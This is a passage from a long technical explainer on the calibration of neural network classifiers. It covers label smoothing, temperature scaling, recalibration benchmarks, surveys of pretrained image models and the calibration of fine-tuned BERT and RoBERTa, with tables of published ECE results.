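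Label smoothing pushes every training example of a class to the same distance from all the other classes. Hard labels produce broad clusters in which each example has its own pattern of similarities to other classes, while smoothing produces tight clusters. Müller and colleagues used 600 CIFAR-10 training images of airplanes and dogs to estimate how much information the gap between the two logits contained about which image the network had processed. Late in training with smoothing, the gap contained little information beyond the image's class.

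*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes the conclusion that smoothing a teacher's labels harms distillation. In its experiments, the teacher's accuracy determined how good the student became, whether or not the teacher's labels had been smoothed, and the loss of detail within a class helped the student separate similar classes. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) traces part of the disagreement to the temperature used in distillation. When the teacher was trained on smoothed labels and the temperature is higher, the student's representations of a class spread towards similar classes, and distillation stops helping.

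Müller and colleagues restrict their claim to image classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly. Their translation model got only about 80% of its training words right, so a student model could also learn its mistakes. They consider it unclear whether a teacher trained with or without label smoothing would be better in that case.

### Lower confidence and better confidence

These experiments are good evidence that the training target affects confidence, since changing it reduced ECE several-fold on CIFAR-100 while the architecture, normalization and weight decay stayed the same. But limiting confidence would lower it whatever had raised it, so the reduction doesn't show that one-hot targets are the only cause. ECE also still differed between networks. On CIFAR-100 it was higher for the 110-layer ResNet than for the 50-layer one under cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal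 loss.

Lower confidence also doesn't mean that a network is less confident in its mistakes than in its right answers. Wang and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of CIFAR-10 data and found the regularization strength that gave the lowest ECE for each amount. The best strength fell as accuracy rose. They conclude that these regularization methods mainly bring the average confidence down to the average accuracy and don't adjust confidence to each example.

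Mukhoti and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with either cross-entropy or focal loss. Late in training, the loss on misclassified test images rose much less in the focal-loss networks. But these networks were also less confident in their correct answers, and the entropy of their wrong predictions was only slightly higher.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting a model's own errors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, report the same for most confidence estimation methods. Huang and colleagues cite a dozen papers that report negative findings on training-time methods and add that these methods tend to reduce accuracy.

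Mukhoti and colleagues also tested how well the entropy of a network's predictions separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and used the house numbers of SVHN as the unfamiliar images. For a 110-layer ResNet, AUROC was 0.62 with cross-entropy, 0.69 with label smoothing and 0.97 with focal loss (γ = 3). For a wide residual network, it was 0.97, 0.85 and 0.98, in the same order. Focal loss greatly improved the first network and barely changed the second. Label smoothing is meant to discourage overconfidence, but it made the second network clearly worse at recognising unfamiliar images.

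## What rescaling after training shows: temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's confidence after training without changing its weights. It divides every logit by the same number, the temperature *T*, so it can correct only logits that are too large or too small overall. If it removes most of a network's calibration error, then most of that error came from the scale of the logits.

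### The method step by step

With logits *z*ₖ, the rescaled probability of class *k* is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. The classifier's confidence on the news article with logits 2, 1 and 0 was 66.5%. With *T* = 2, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 50.6%.

To find the right *T*, a developer does the following.

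1. She sets aside labelled examples that the network never trains on and divides them into a calibration set and a test set. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, calibrated on 5,000 and tested on 10,000.
2. She runs the trained network once on the calibration set and stores the logits and the labels.
3. She searches for the *T* that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the stored logits.
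4. She divides the test logits by this *T* and compares ECE and NLL before and after.

The calibration set has to be separate from the training set, because the best *T* on training examples that the network classifies perfectly would be zero.

For the two-class model with a logit margin of 5 and an accuracy of 90%, the best margin was ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so the temperature is *T* = 5/ln 9 ≈ 2.28. Dividing the logits by *T* lowers confidence from 99.3% to 90%.

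The best *T* is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that NLL is a convex function of 1/*T* and has a single minimum if the calibration set contains at least one misclassified example. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations, which take a fraction of a second. At the minimum, the NLL equals the average entropy of the rescaled predictions, which is the loss those predictions would have if their probabilities were right. In the two-class example, the NLL before scaling was 0.507 and the entropy was only 0.040.

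Temperature scaling works without the logits, because dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by *T* gives the same result. According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox used the same parameter in 1958 to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated.

### One parameter against thousands

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible methods, all fitted on the same calibration data. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with its own weighted sum of all the logits plus an offset. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency of the class among calibration examples in the same bin, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. The table gives the ECE on test data for seven of their 19 combinations of dataset and network.

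| Dataset and network | Unscaled | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% | 2.66% | 4.99% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 4.85% | 2.02% | 2.09% | 13.24% | 6.48% | 2.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% | 0.58% | 0.81% |
| Birds, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.00% | 21.13% | 4.34% | 5.22% |
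| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | no solution | 4.36% | 4.77% |
| 20 Newsgroups, text network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 4.61% | 9.10% | 3.60% | 5.52% |
| Reuters news, text network | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.66% | 1.58% | 1.75% | 1.15% |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number after training, removed 92% of the ResNet-110's calibration error on CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues write that it beat all other methods on images, which slightly overstates their results. It had the lowest expected calibration error in 10 of the 15 image cases and in none of the four text cases. But it was within one percentage point of the best method in all 19 cases, and it increased the error only on Reuters, where the network was already well calibrated.

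Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so its failure with 100 classes comes from overfitting. It has 10,100 parameters in that case, and Guo and colleagues fitted them on 5,000 images. It also raised the ResNet-110's error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%. With ten classes it has only 110 parameters, and it worked nearly as well as temperature scaling.

Vector scaling gives more evidence about the cause of the miscalibration. It can fit a different multiplier for each class, but the fitted multipliers were almost equal, and its ECE was close to that of temperature scaling. The ResNet's logits were therefore too large by about the same factor for all classes. Guo and colleagues conclude that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional".

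The theory of logit growth predicts this. Guo and colleagues also fitted *T* repeatedly while training a network on CIFAR-100, and the best value kept rising. However, the cause of the growth can't be identified from the size of *T*, because extra epochs, weak weight decay, a larger network and other factors could all stretch the logits in the same way.

### Calibration error and refinement error

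A low ECE after recalibration is not enough to show that the probabilities have improved. Histogram binning reduced the ResNet-110's ECE to 2.66%, but it raised the error rate from 27.8% to 34.8% and barely reduced NLL, from 1.50 to 1.44. Temperature scaling reduced NLL to 1.04 without changing the error rate.

The split of the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which Berta and colleagues use for early stopping, separates the two effects. Let *f* be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives an input, and let *C* be the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive exactly that list. For NLL, the split is

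$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k C_k \ln \frac{C_k}{f_k}\Bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\sum_k C_k \ln C_k\Bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The calibration term is zero only if the classifier's probabilities match the true frequencies, and the refinement term depends only on those frequencies.

Suppose a two-class classifier is 99% confident on half of its inputs and 80% confident on the other half, and is right on 95% of the first half and 60% of the second.

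| Confidence | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 0.240 | 0.041 | 0.199 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.778 | 0.105 | 0.673 |
| Average: 89.5% | 77.5% | 0.509 | 0.073 | 0.436 |

Even perfect recalibration would lower the loss only from 0.509 to 0.436, because most of the loss comes from the classifier's inability to tell the classes apart in the second half.

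Applying a function to a classifier's output cannot lower its refinement error. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) explain in *CalArena*, a benchmark of recalibration methods, that the refinement error stays the same if the function gives different outputs different values, and can rise if it merges any of them. Temperature scaling keeps different outputs different, but histogram binning merges some of them.

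Any reduction in expected NLL from temperature scaling is therefore a reduction in calibration error, as *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out for two-class tasks. The drop in test NLL after scaling thus gives a rough estimate of how much overconfidence had raised it in Guo and colleagues' networks. On CIFAR-100, scaling lowered the ResNet-110's test NLL by 30%, from 1.498 to 1.044, but lowered LeNet-5's by less than 1%, from 1.664 to 1.656. The gap between the two networks grew from 0.17 to 0.61 in the ResNet's favor. The ResNet already separated the classes much better before scaling, but its inflated logits offset most of that advantage in NLL.

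Some refinement error comes from information lost when a model reduces a detailed input to a score, rather than from unpredictable labels. Suppose a calibrated two-class classifier gives 90% confidence to every input, but is always right on half of them and right on 80% of the rest. Its NLL is 0.325. If it gave 100% confidence to the first half and 80% to the second, its NLL would be 0.250. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that calibration curves can't reveal this loss. Temperature scaling can't recover the lost information.

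### What happens to the predicted class and the ranking

Dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so temperature scaling never changes the predicted class or the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits preserves the predicted class for all possible inputs, apart from adding the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. Any more flexible method that preserves every prediction must therefore be nonlinear.

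In two-class tasks, temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of examples by confidence, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a larger gap gives higher confidence at every temperature. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it doesn't change. A user who sends the least confident tenth of answers to a human reviewer would send the same answers before and after scaling.

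With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, because the confidence after scaling also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. Here are two inputs to a three-class classifier.

| Logits | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3.5, −10 | 62.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.2, 0, 0 | 62.4% | 47.7% |

The second input has slightly higher confidence at *T* = 1, but the first has much higher confidence at *T* = 2. The first input has only one strong competing class, so its confidence can't fall much below 50% until *T* is very large. The second has two equally strong competing classes, and both gain probability as *T* rises.

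The refinement error is the same at both temperatures, because it depends on the whole list of probabilities, and lists that were different remain different. Only the ranking of examples by top probability has changed, and this seems to have little effect in practice. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) measured how well a network's accuracy holds up when it rejects its least confident answers. On CIFAR-100, a single temperature lowered a ResNet-50's score from 93.96 to 93.62, where higher is better. On Tiny-ImageNet, the score fell from 79.84 to 79.58, well within the variation between training runs.

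### Errors that vary from input to input

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, including those that were already calibrated or underconfident. In the two-group example above, calibrating the 99% group requires a temperature of 1.56, and calibrating the 80% group requires 3.42. The best single temperature, 1.82, changes their confidences to 92.5% and 68.1%, so the first group becomes underconfident by 2.5 points and the second remains overconfident by 8. ECE falls from 12.0% to 5.3%, and the calibration part of the loss falls by 87%.

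A single temperature can remove all the calibration error in some idealised cases. Berta and colleagues prove this for a linear two-class model when the classes are equally common and their inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread. If one class is more common, temperature scaling also needs an offset. Real networks may not meet these conditions, and Mattei and Loureiro consider it an open question why temperature scaling works as well as it does.

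An alternative is to predict a separate temperature for each input. Joy and colleagues did this with two small networks that take the classifier's internal features as input. One learns the typical features of each class, and the other converts an input's similarity to each class into a temperature. Both train on held-out data, usually in under a minute, and the classifier doesn't change.

Learning the temperatures during the classifier's own training would not have worked, because a network that fits nearly all of its training data makes almost no wrong predictions on that data to stop the temperatures from falling.

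The table compares the ECE of their networks, averaged over several training runs. The corrupted images have added noise, blur or other distortions.

| Test data and network | Unscaled | Single *T* | *T* for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 2.15% | 0.93% | 0.76% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.75% | 1.41% | 1.13% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 5.76% | 3.76% | 2.95% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8.92% | 7.64% | 4.51% |
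| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 18.48% | 12.72% | 10.86% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 24.27% | 11.78% | 11.69% |

Input-dependent temperatures gave a lower ECE than a single temperature in every row, but often by less than the variation between training runs. The largest gain was on Tiny-ImageNet. The comparison may also favour input-dependent temperatures, because Joy and colleagues trained them by minimising cross-entropy but chose the single temperature by minimising ECE, which depends on the choice of bins.

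The method also slightly improved the networks' ability to reject wrong answers. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ResNet-50's rejection score rose from 79.84 without scaling to 81.26. Recalibration can't lower refinement error if it uses only the classifier's output, but an input-dependent temperature also uses the features, which may contain information about likely mistakes that is missing from the final probabilities.

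### Richer functions of the output

Work after Guo and colleagues' paper shows that the effect of extra parameters depends on how the developer controls them, although the paper's results seem to suggest that they are useless or harmful. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) kept all the parameters of matrix scaling but added penalties that depend on the number of classes and calibration examples.

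The CalArena benchmark tested this method and dozens of others in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a trained model with a dataset. It ranks methods by how much they lower the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label. The Brier score is strictly proper, so a method can't do well by improving calibration at the expense of refinement. A method's win rate is the average share of its competitors, including the unadjusted model, that it beats in an experiment.

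On the 20 multiclass image experiments, structured matrix scaling had a win rate of almost 95%, compared with less than 20% for the unadjusted models. Ordinary matrix scaling did not improve substantially on temperature scaling. These networks must therefore have some miscalibration that a common scale factor can't correct but a well-penalised method can. But win rates don't measure the size of the improvement, so these figures don't show how much error temperature scaling leaves.

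The benchmark also included 832 two-class experiments with older model types on tabular data. In those experiments, no method consistently beat the unadjusted models. The best win rate was about 60%, compared with about 50% for no adjustment. Overconfidence that a simple correction can fix was much more common in the image networks.

Binning methods scored well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. Many recalibrate each class separately and then rescale the results to add up to one, and Huang and colleagues note that the rescaling can undo the calibration. The benchmark didn't include language models, so its rankings may not carry over to fine-tuned text classifiers.

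### Small or mislabelled calibration sets

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, *T*, but still needs enough examples to estimate it. In the two-class model with a margin of 5, *T* depends only on the accuracy measured on the calibration set. With 100 examples, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 points, so two-thirds of the time the fitted *T* would fall between about 1.9 and 2.6, and the final confidence between 87% and 93%. With 5,000 examples, the standard error is 0.4 points.

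Temperature scaling does worst when the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set. NLL then keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, so the fit pushes confidence towards 100%. A model with 90% accuracy has a 12% chance of getting all of 20 examples right, and one with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of getting all of 100 right. Accurate models therefore need larger calibration sets. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either keeping *T* at 1 or above, so that scaling can't raise confidence, or adding a small amount of smoothing to the fit. The lower limit is safe for an overconfident model, but it would stop scaling from correcting an underconfident one.

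Wrong calibration labels bias the fitted temperature, and a larger calibration set wouldn't remove the bias. Its direction depends on the kind of mistake. If 5% of the calibration labels in the two-class example are flipped at random, the measured accuracy is 86% instead of 90%, the fitted temperature is 2.75, and the model ends up underconfident by 4 points. But if the labels repeat half of the model's own mistakes, the measured accuracy is 95%, the fitted temperature is 1.70, and the model remains overconfident by 5 points.

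This matters in practice where reliable labels are expensive. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) used 262,276 Reddit posts about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation, and labelled each post by the forum it appeared in, which is not a diagnosis. A temperature fitted to these labels calibrates the model's prediction of the forum and may be wrong for predicting the poster's condition.

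### Data from another source

Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration and test data come from the same source. If accuracy falls on new data but the logits stay about as large, the old temperature is too low. In the two-class example, suppose accuracy drops to 75% on data from another source and the margin stays at 5. The model is then overconfident by 24 points without scaling and still by 15 points with *T* = 2.28.

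The experiments with corrupted images follow this pattern. Joy and colleagues' ResNet-50 was 93% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 71% accurate on corrupted ones. A single temperature reduced ECE to 1.41% on the ordinary images but only to 12.72% on the corrupted ones. Input-dependent temperatures, which could rise when an image looks unusual, still left an ECE of 10.86% on the corrupted images.

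The direction of the correction can also change. Boulila and colleagues fine-tuned 12 text encoders, rescaled each one separately and averaged the probabilities of three of them. The average was underconfident on posts from the original collection, with a best temperature of 0.886. This can happen because an average is less confident than its members when they disagree. On a separate Reddit dataset with different authors, the average was overconfident and needed a temperature above 1. Using 0.886 there would have raised its confidence further and been worse than no scaling.

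## Surveys of many pretrained image classifiers

Surveys compare the calibration of dozens or hundreds of finished models on the same test images, whereas the controlled experiments changed one factor at a time in a few networks, most of them trained from scratch on small images. Surveys cover the models that developers use, and one family of accurate, well-calibrated models is enough to refute a general claim such as "more accurate networks are always more overconfident".

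Surveys are much weaker evidence about causes, because published model families differ in architecture, pretraining data, loss, data augmentation and training length at once. If every transformer in a survey was also pretrained on 300 million photographs, the transformers' advantage over convolutional networks could come from the architecture or the photographs. Adding more models from the same families doesn't help, because they share the same combination of features. The sample is also selective, since few people publish a network with poor accuracy.

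### 180 models from 16 families

For *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a team at Google Research tested 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and 78 related test sets. They fitted a temperature for each model on 10,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and measured ECE on the other 40,000, using 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions.

Two of the newest families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, were both accurate and well calibrated. ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes words, while MLP-Mixer processes patches using only simple fully connected layers. Both did better than older networks such as AlexNet, from 2012, and the ImageNet networks of Guo and colleagues. CLIP, which matches images to written class names and was not trained on ImageNet labels, was also well calibrated for its accuracy. The team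 found that accurate networks no longer tended to be poorly calibrated.

Most of the models were slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. Differences in average confidence can hide other differences between families, so the team also compared the models after temperature scaling, and the families then differed more clearly. At any given accuracy, ViT was better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large labelled datasets, and BiT was better calibrated than SimCLR, a ResNet pretrained without labels.

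On shifted data, such as ImageNet images with added blur or noise, calibration generally got worse, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. Models that were accurate on shifted data also tended to be well calibrated there.

### Model size and pretraining within a family

Comparisons within a family are closer to a controlled experiment. In most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary images after scaling, but they made fewer errors. On strongly corrupted images, larger models were usually better calibrated. In ResNeXt-WSL, a family pretrained on billions of social-media hashtags, larger models were better calibrated on ordinary images too.

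The team tested the effect of pretraining data by comparing BiT models pretrained on three datasets of very different sizes and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives ECE after temperature scaling for a small model with 25.5 million parameters and a large one with 387.9 million.

| Pretraining data | Images | Small model (R50x1) | Large model (R101x3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
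| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

Pretraining on more than 200 times as many images (the team rounds this to 300) made no difference to the small model and had no consistent effect on the large one. Increasing the parameter count 15-fold raised ECE by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

Some of these small errors are probably sampling noise. With 40,000 images in 100 bins, each bin holds 400. If a model's true accuracy in a bin is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 1.6 points between confidence and accuracy. At a true accuracy of 95%, the gap would average about 0.9 points. A small benefit from more pretraining data would therefore be hard to detect in these figures.

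The noise is also larger for less accurate models, and it grows with the number of bins. The team found that among BiT models, changing the number of bins could reverse the relationship between accuracy and ECE. With 100 bins, the noise should make large, accurate models look better calibrated than they are. Their ECE was still higher, so the effect of size within a family is probably real.

Longer pretraining had a clearer effect, again improving accuracy but worsening calibration. The team varied the number of training steps on the same pretraining data. For the large BiT model, longer pretraining lowered the error rate on ImageNet from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised ECE by less than one point, from 1.9% to 2.8%.

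An increase of this size rarely matters to a user who rejects doubtful answers. The team compared the cost of using the largest BiT model, whose error rate was about 8 points lower, with that of the smallest, whose ECE was 0.9 points lower. The larger model had the lower cost as long as the user rejected no more than 70% of the answers. This result does not apply directly to soft labels, which use the probabilities themselves.

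### Fine-tuning on a few thousand images

All the models in the Google survey except CLIP had ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images for their final training. Developers who fine-tune a model for their own task usually have far fewer. Guo and colleagues came closer to this situation when they fine-tuned two pretrained networks on photographs of birds and cars. The table compares these networks with two that they evaluated on ImageNet.

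| Dataset and network | Training images per class | Test error | ECE | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 30 | 22.5% | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 41 | 14.3% | 4.30% | 2.35% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1,300 | 22.3% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 1,300 | 22.6% | 6.28% | 1.99% |

The bird network and the ImageNet ResNet had almost the same error rate, but the bird network's ECE was much higher, even though it was shallower. This is consistent with the theory that a network becomes overconfident once it can fit all its labels, which is easier with 30 images per class than with 1,300. The car network matches the theory less well. It had nearly as few images per class as the bird network, but its ECE was 30% of its error rate, compared with 41% for the bird network and 25% to 28% for the ImageNet networks. The difference might come from how closely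 each network fitted its training data, which Guo and colleagues don't report.

The bird network's high ECE before temperature scaling is consistent with the BiT experiment, which measured an ECE of about 1.8% after scaling. Scaling reduced the bird network's ECE to 1.85%, although the two measurements used different bins and test sets. Most of the bird network's miscalibration therefore came from the scale of its logits. Scaling also lowered its test NLL by 10%, compared with 3% for the car network.

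### Many architectures, one training recipe

The Google team suspected that architecture was a major cause of the differences between families, especially since the two best families did not use convolutions. They had ruled out model size and the amount of pretraining as full explanations, but had not ruled out other parts of the training recipe. Training many architectures in the same way is a cleaner test.

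In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of 39,234 small convolutional networks from a public collection. Each was trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a subset of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16 × 16 pixel images. Of these networks, 6,466 differed in their connections and operations and trained for 200 epochs. The other 32,768 differed in the number of filters in each layer and trained for 90 epochs.

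The effect of network size on calibration depended on the dataset. On ImageNet16-120, increasing the number of filters in every layer from 8 to 64 raised ECE from 3% to 8%, in line with Guo and colleagues' width experiment. On CIFAR-10, width had only a modest effect. When Tao and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 networks by total number of filters, calibration worsened with size among the smallest groups and then improved as the networks grew further.

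The low error rate on CIFAR-10 may explain this, because it limits how large ECE can be. The most accurate networks classified about 94% of the images correctly and already had an ECE of about 4%. ECE can probably get larger on ImageNet16-120, which has tiny images and many classes.

Tao and colleagues suggest that survivorship bias led earlier researchers to conclude that larger networks are worse calibrated, since those researchers studied only designs that performed well. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tao and colleagues' own networks on ImageNet16-120 also became much worse calibrated as they grew wider.

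They also ranked the networks by ECE on each dataset. A network's rank on CIFAR-10 barely predicted its rank on CIFAR-100 and did not predict its rank on ImageNet16-120. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 rankings were negatively correlated. Similarly, when they fine-tuned 11 vision transformers for 60 epochs from ImageNet weights, the ranking on ImageNet16-120 was only weakly related to the rankings on the two CIFAR datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that a pretrained model that is well calibrated on one dataset will be well calibrated after fine-tuning on another.

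A network's ECE before temperature scaling also did not predict its ECE afterwards. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between networks' ECE rankings before and after scaling was close to zero. A survey that compares only unscaled models mostly ranks them by the size of their logits, which any user with a few thousand labelled examples can correct.

### Recent models that are underconfident

*What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, 2023) compared 523 published ImageNet classifiers. Models trained by knowledge distillation gave consistently better uncertainty estimates than models with ordinary training or with pretraining on a larger dataset. This also suggests that the training target matters, although the distilled models may have differed in other ways too. A group of ViT models did best. One of them could reach 99% accuracy on 47% of the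 ImageNet test images by rejecting the rest, while EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach 99% however many images it rejected. That test measures discrimination, so it shows only that the ViT was better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) on ImageNet. The recent models were more accurate, but all three were underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, so its mean confidence was about 77% if it was underconfident at every confidence level. The older ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%.

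Hekler and colleagues present this as a new trade-off between accuracy and calibration, in contrast to the Google team's findings. Temperature scaling removes most of the trade-off. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the ViT's to 2.1%, which left ConvNeXt, the more accurate model, slightly better calibrated. The Google team had also seen underconfidence in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only one trained with label smoothing.

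Underconfidence can make a model look robust on shifted data. Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and 77% mean confidence, and on blurred images these fall to 76% and 72%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 4 because confidence fell less than accuracy. If the developer had first scaled the model's mean confidence up to 86% on ordinary images, it might be 81% on the blurred ones. The model would then be overconfident by 5 points, so scaling would have made its calibration on those images worse.

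Hekler and colleagues observed both effects. The recent models' ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ordinary ImageNet images, while the older models' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. On heavily corrupted images, applying a temperature fitted on ordinary images raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest severity and by 3.4 points at the highest.

They also fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four medical image collections, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans. They trained a new last layer first and then the whole network, choosing the settings by accuracy. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets. This is the reverse of the Google team's ranking on ImageNet and counts against the idea that non-convolutional networks are better calibrated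 in general.

### Changed recipes and the earlier experiments

The surveys contradict one reading of Guo and colleagues' paper, that networks become more overconfident as they become newer and more accurate, but they don't contradict its experiments. Guo and colleagues varied size while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed, and when other researchers did the same, larger models often had a higher ECE on ordinary images. The increase was small among the pretrained models and large in Tao and colleagues' networks on ImageNet16-120. There were exceptions, such as the larger networks on CIFAR-10.

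There is fairly good evidence that a recent model's training, more than its architecture, determines whether it is overconfident or underconfident. Hekler and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 and BEiT-B/16, which are both transformers that use patches of 16 × 16 pixels but were pretrained differently. BEiT, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images before it saw any labels, was underconfident on ImageNet. The ViT belonged to the older group, whose overconfidence became extreme as the images became more corrupted. Fine-tuning also changed how the recent models behaved. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images in one of their medical datasets, ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the recent models' robustness on ImageNet came from their training, particularly pretraining on vast amounts of similar data.

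Hekler and colleagues did not isolate which part of the training lowers confidence. Their candidates include model design, the scale and variety of the pretraining data, and stronger augmentation and regularization. They mention CutMix, a newer technique that pastes part of one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion. Like mixup and label smoothing, CutMix gives the network targets below 100%, so it could plausibly lower confidence.

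The Google team trained EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of label smoothing. More smoothing gave lower confidence, and the amount that gave the lowest ECE before scaling depended on how corrupted the test images were. This is expected if smoothing only shifts the average confidence. The 2025 survey covered only six models, so it is unclear how common underconfidence is among recent image classifiers.

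A developer who fine-tunes an image model therefore has to check on held-out data whether it is overconfident or underconfident. Restricting the temperature to 1 or above, for instance, would leave ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet at 9.4%.

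## Fine-tuned encoder transformers, in-domain and out-of-domain

Many text classifiers are encoder transformers, networks that read a whole text at once and turn it into features for a small final layer. Two widely used ones, BERT and RoBERTa, were pretrained to fill in masked words in large collections of text. They have the same design and about 110 million parameters each, but RoBERTa was trained on more text and for more steps.

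Fine-tuning such a model combines several conditions that were associated with overconfidence in image networks. The model is large, it usually trains on one-hot labels, and the usual weight decay hardly changes its weights. But measurements of its calibration conflict. The same BERT model had an in-domain ECE of about 2.5% in one 2020 paper and up to 11.6% in another.

### Low calibration error on large datasets

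Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared BERT and RoBERTa with two smaller networks, Decomposable Attention (DA, 382,000 parameters) and ESIM (4 million parameters). Both smaller networks use LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word. Only their word vectors were pretrained, on general text.

Each task had one dataset for training and in-domain testing and another for out-of-domain testing:

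- In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The in-domain dataset was SNLI, and the out-of-domain one was MNLI, which covers more kinds of text.
- In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two texts mean the same. It trained on question pairs from the website Quora (QQP) and was also tested on pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
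- In commonsense reasoning, it picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. The in-domain dataset was SWAG, and the out-of-domain one was HellaSWAG, a harder set that exploits the weaknesses of pretrained models.

BERT and RoBERTa were trained for at most three epochs, with early stopping on held-out data. The table gives ECE, computed with ten bins and averaged over five runs, with accuracy in brackets.

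| Test data | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 1.02% (84.6%) | 1.33% (88.3%) | 2.54% (90.0%) | 1.93% (91.2%) |
| QQP (in-domain) | 3.37% (85.9%) | 3.65% (87.8%) | 2.71% (90.3%) | 2.33% (91.1%) |
| SWAG (in-domain) | 5.98% (46.8%) | 7.01% (52.1%) | 2.49% (79.4%) | 1.76% (82.5%) |
| MNLI | 8.79% (57.1%) | 12.78% (60.9%) | 7.03% (73.5%) | 3.62% (78.8%) |
| TwitterPPDB | 9.79% (83.4%) | 8.38% (84.0%) | 8.51% (87.6%) | 9.55% (86.7%) |
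| HellaSWAG | 40.37% (32.5%) | 19.57% (32.1%) | 12.62% (34.5%) | 11.93% (41.7%) |

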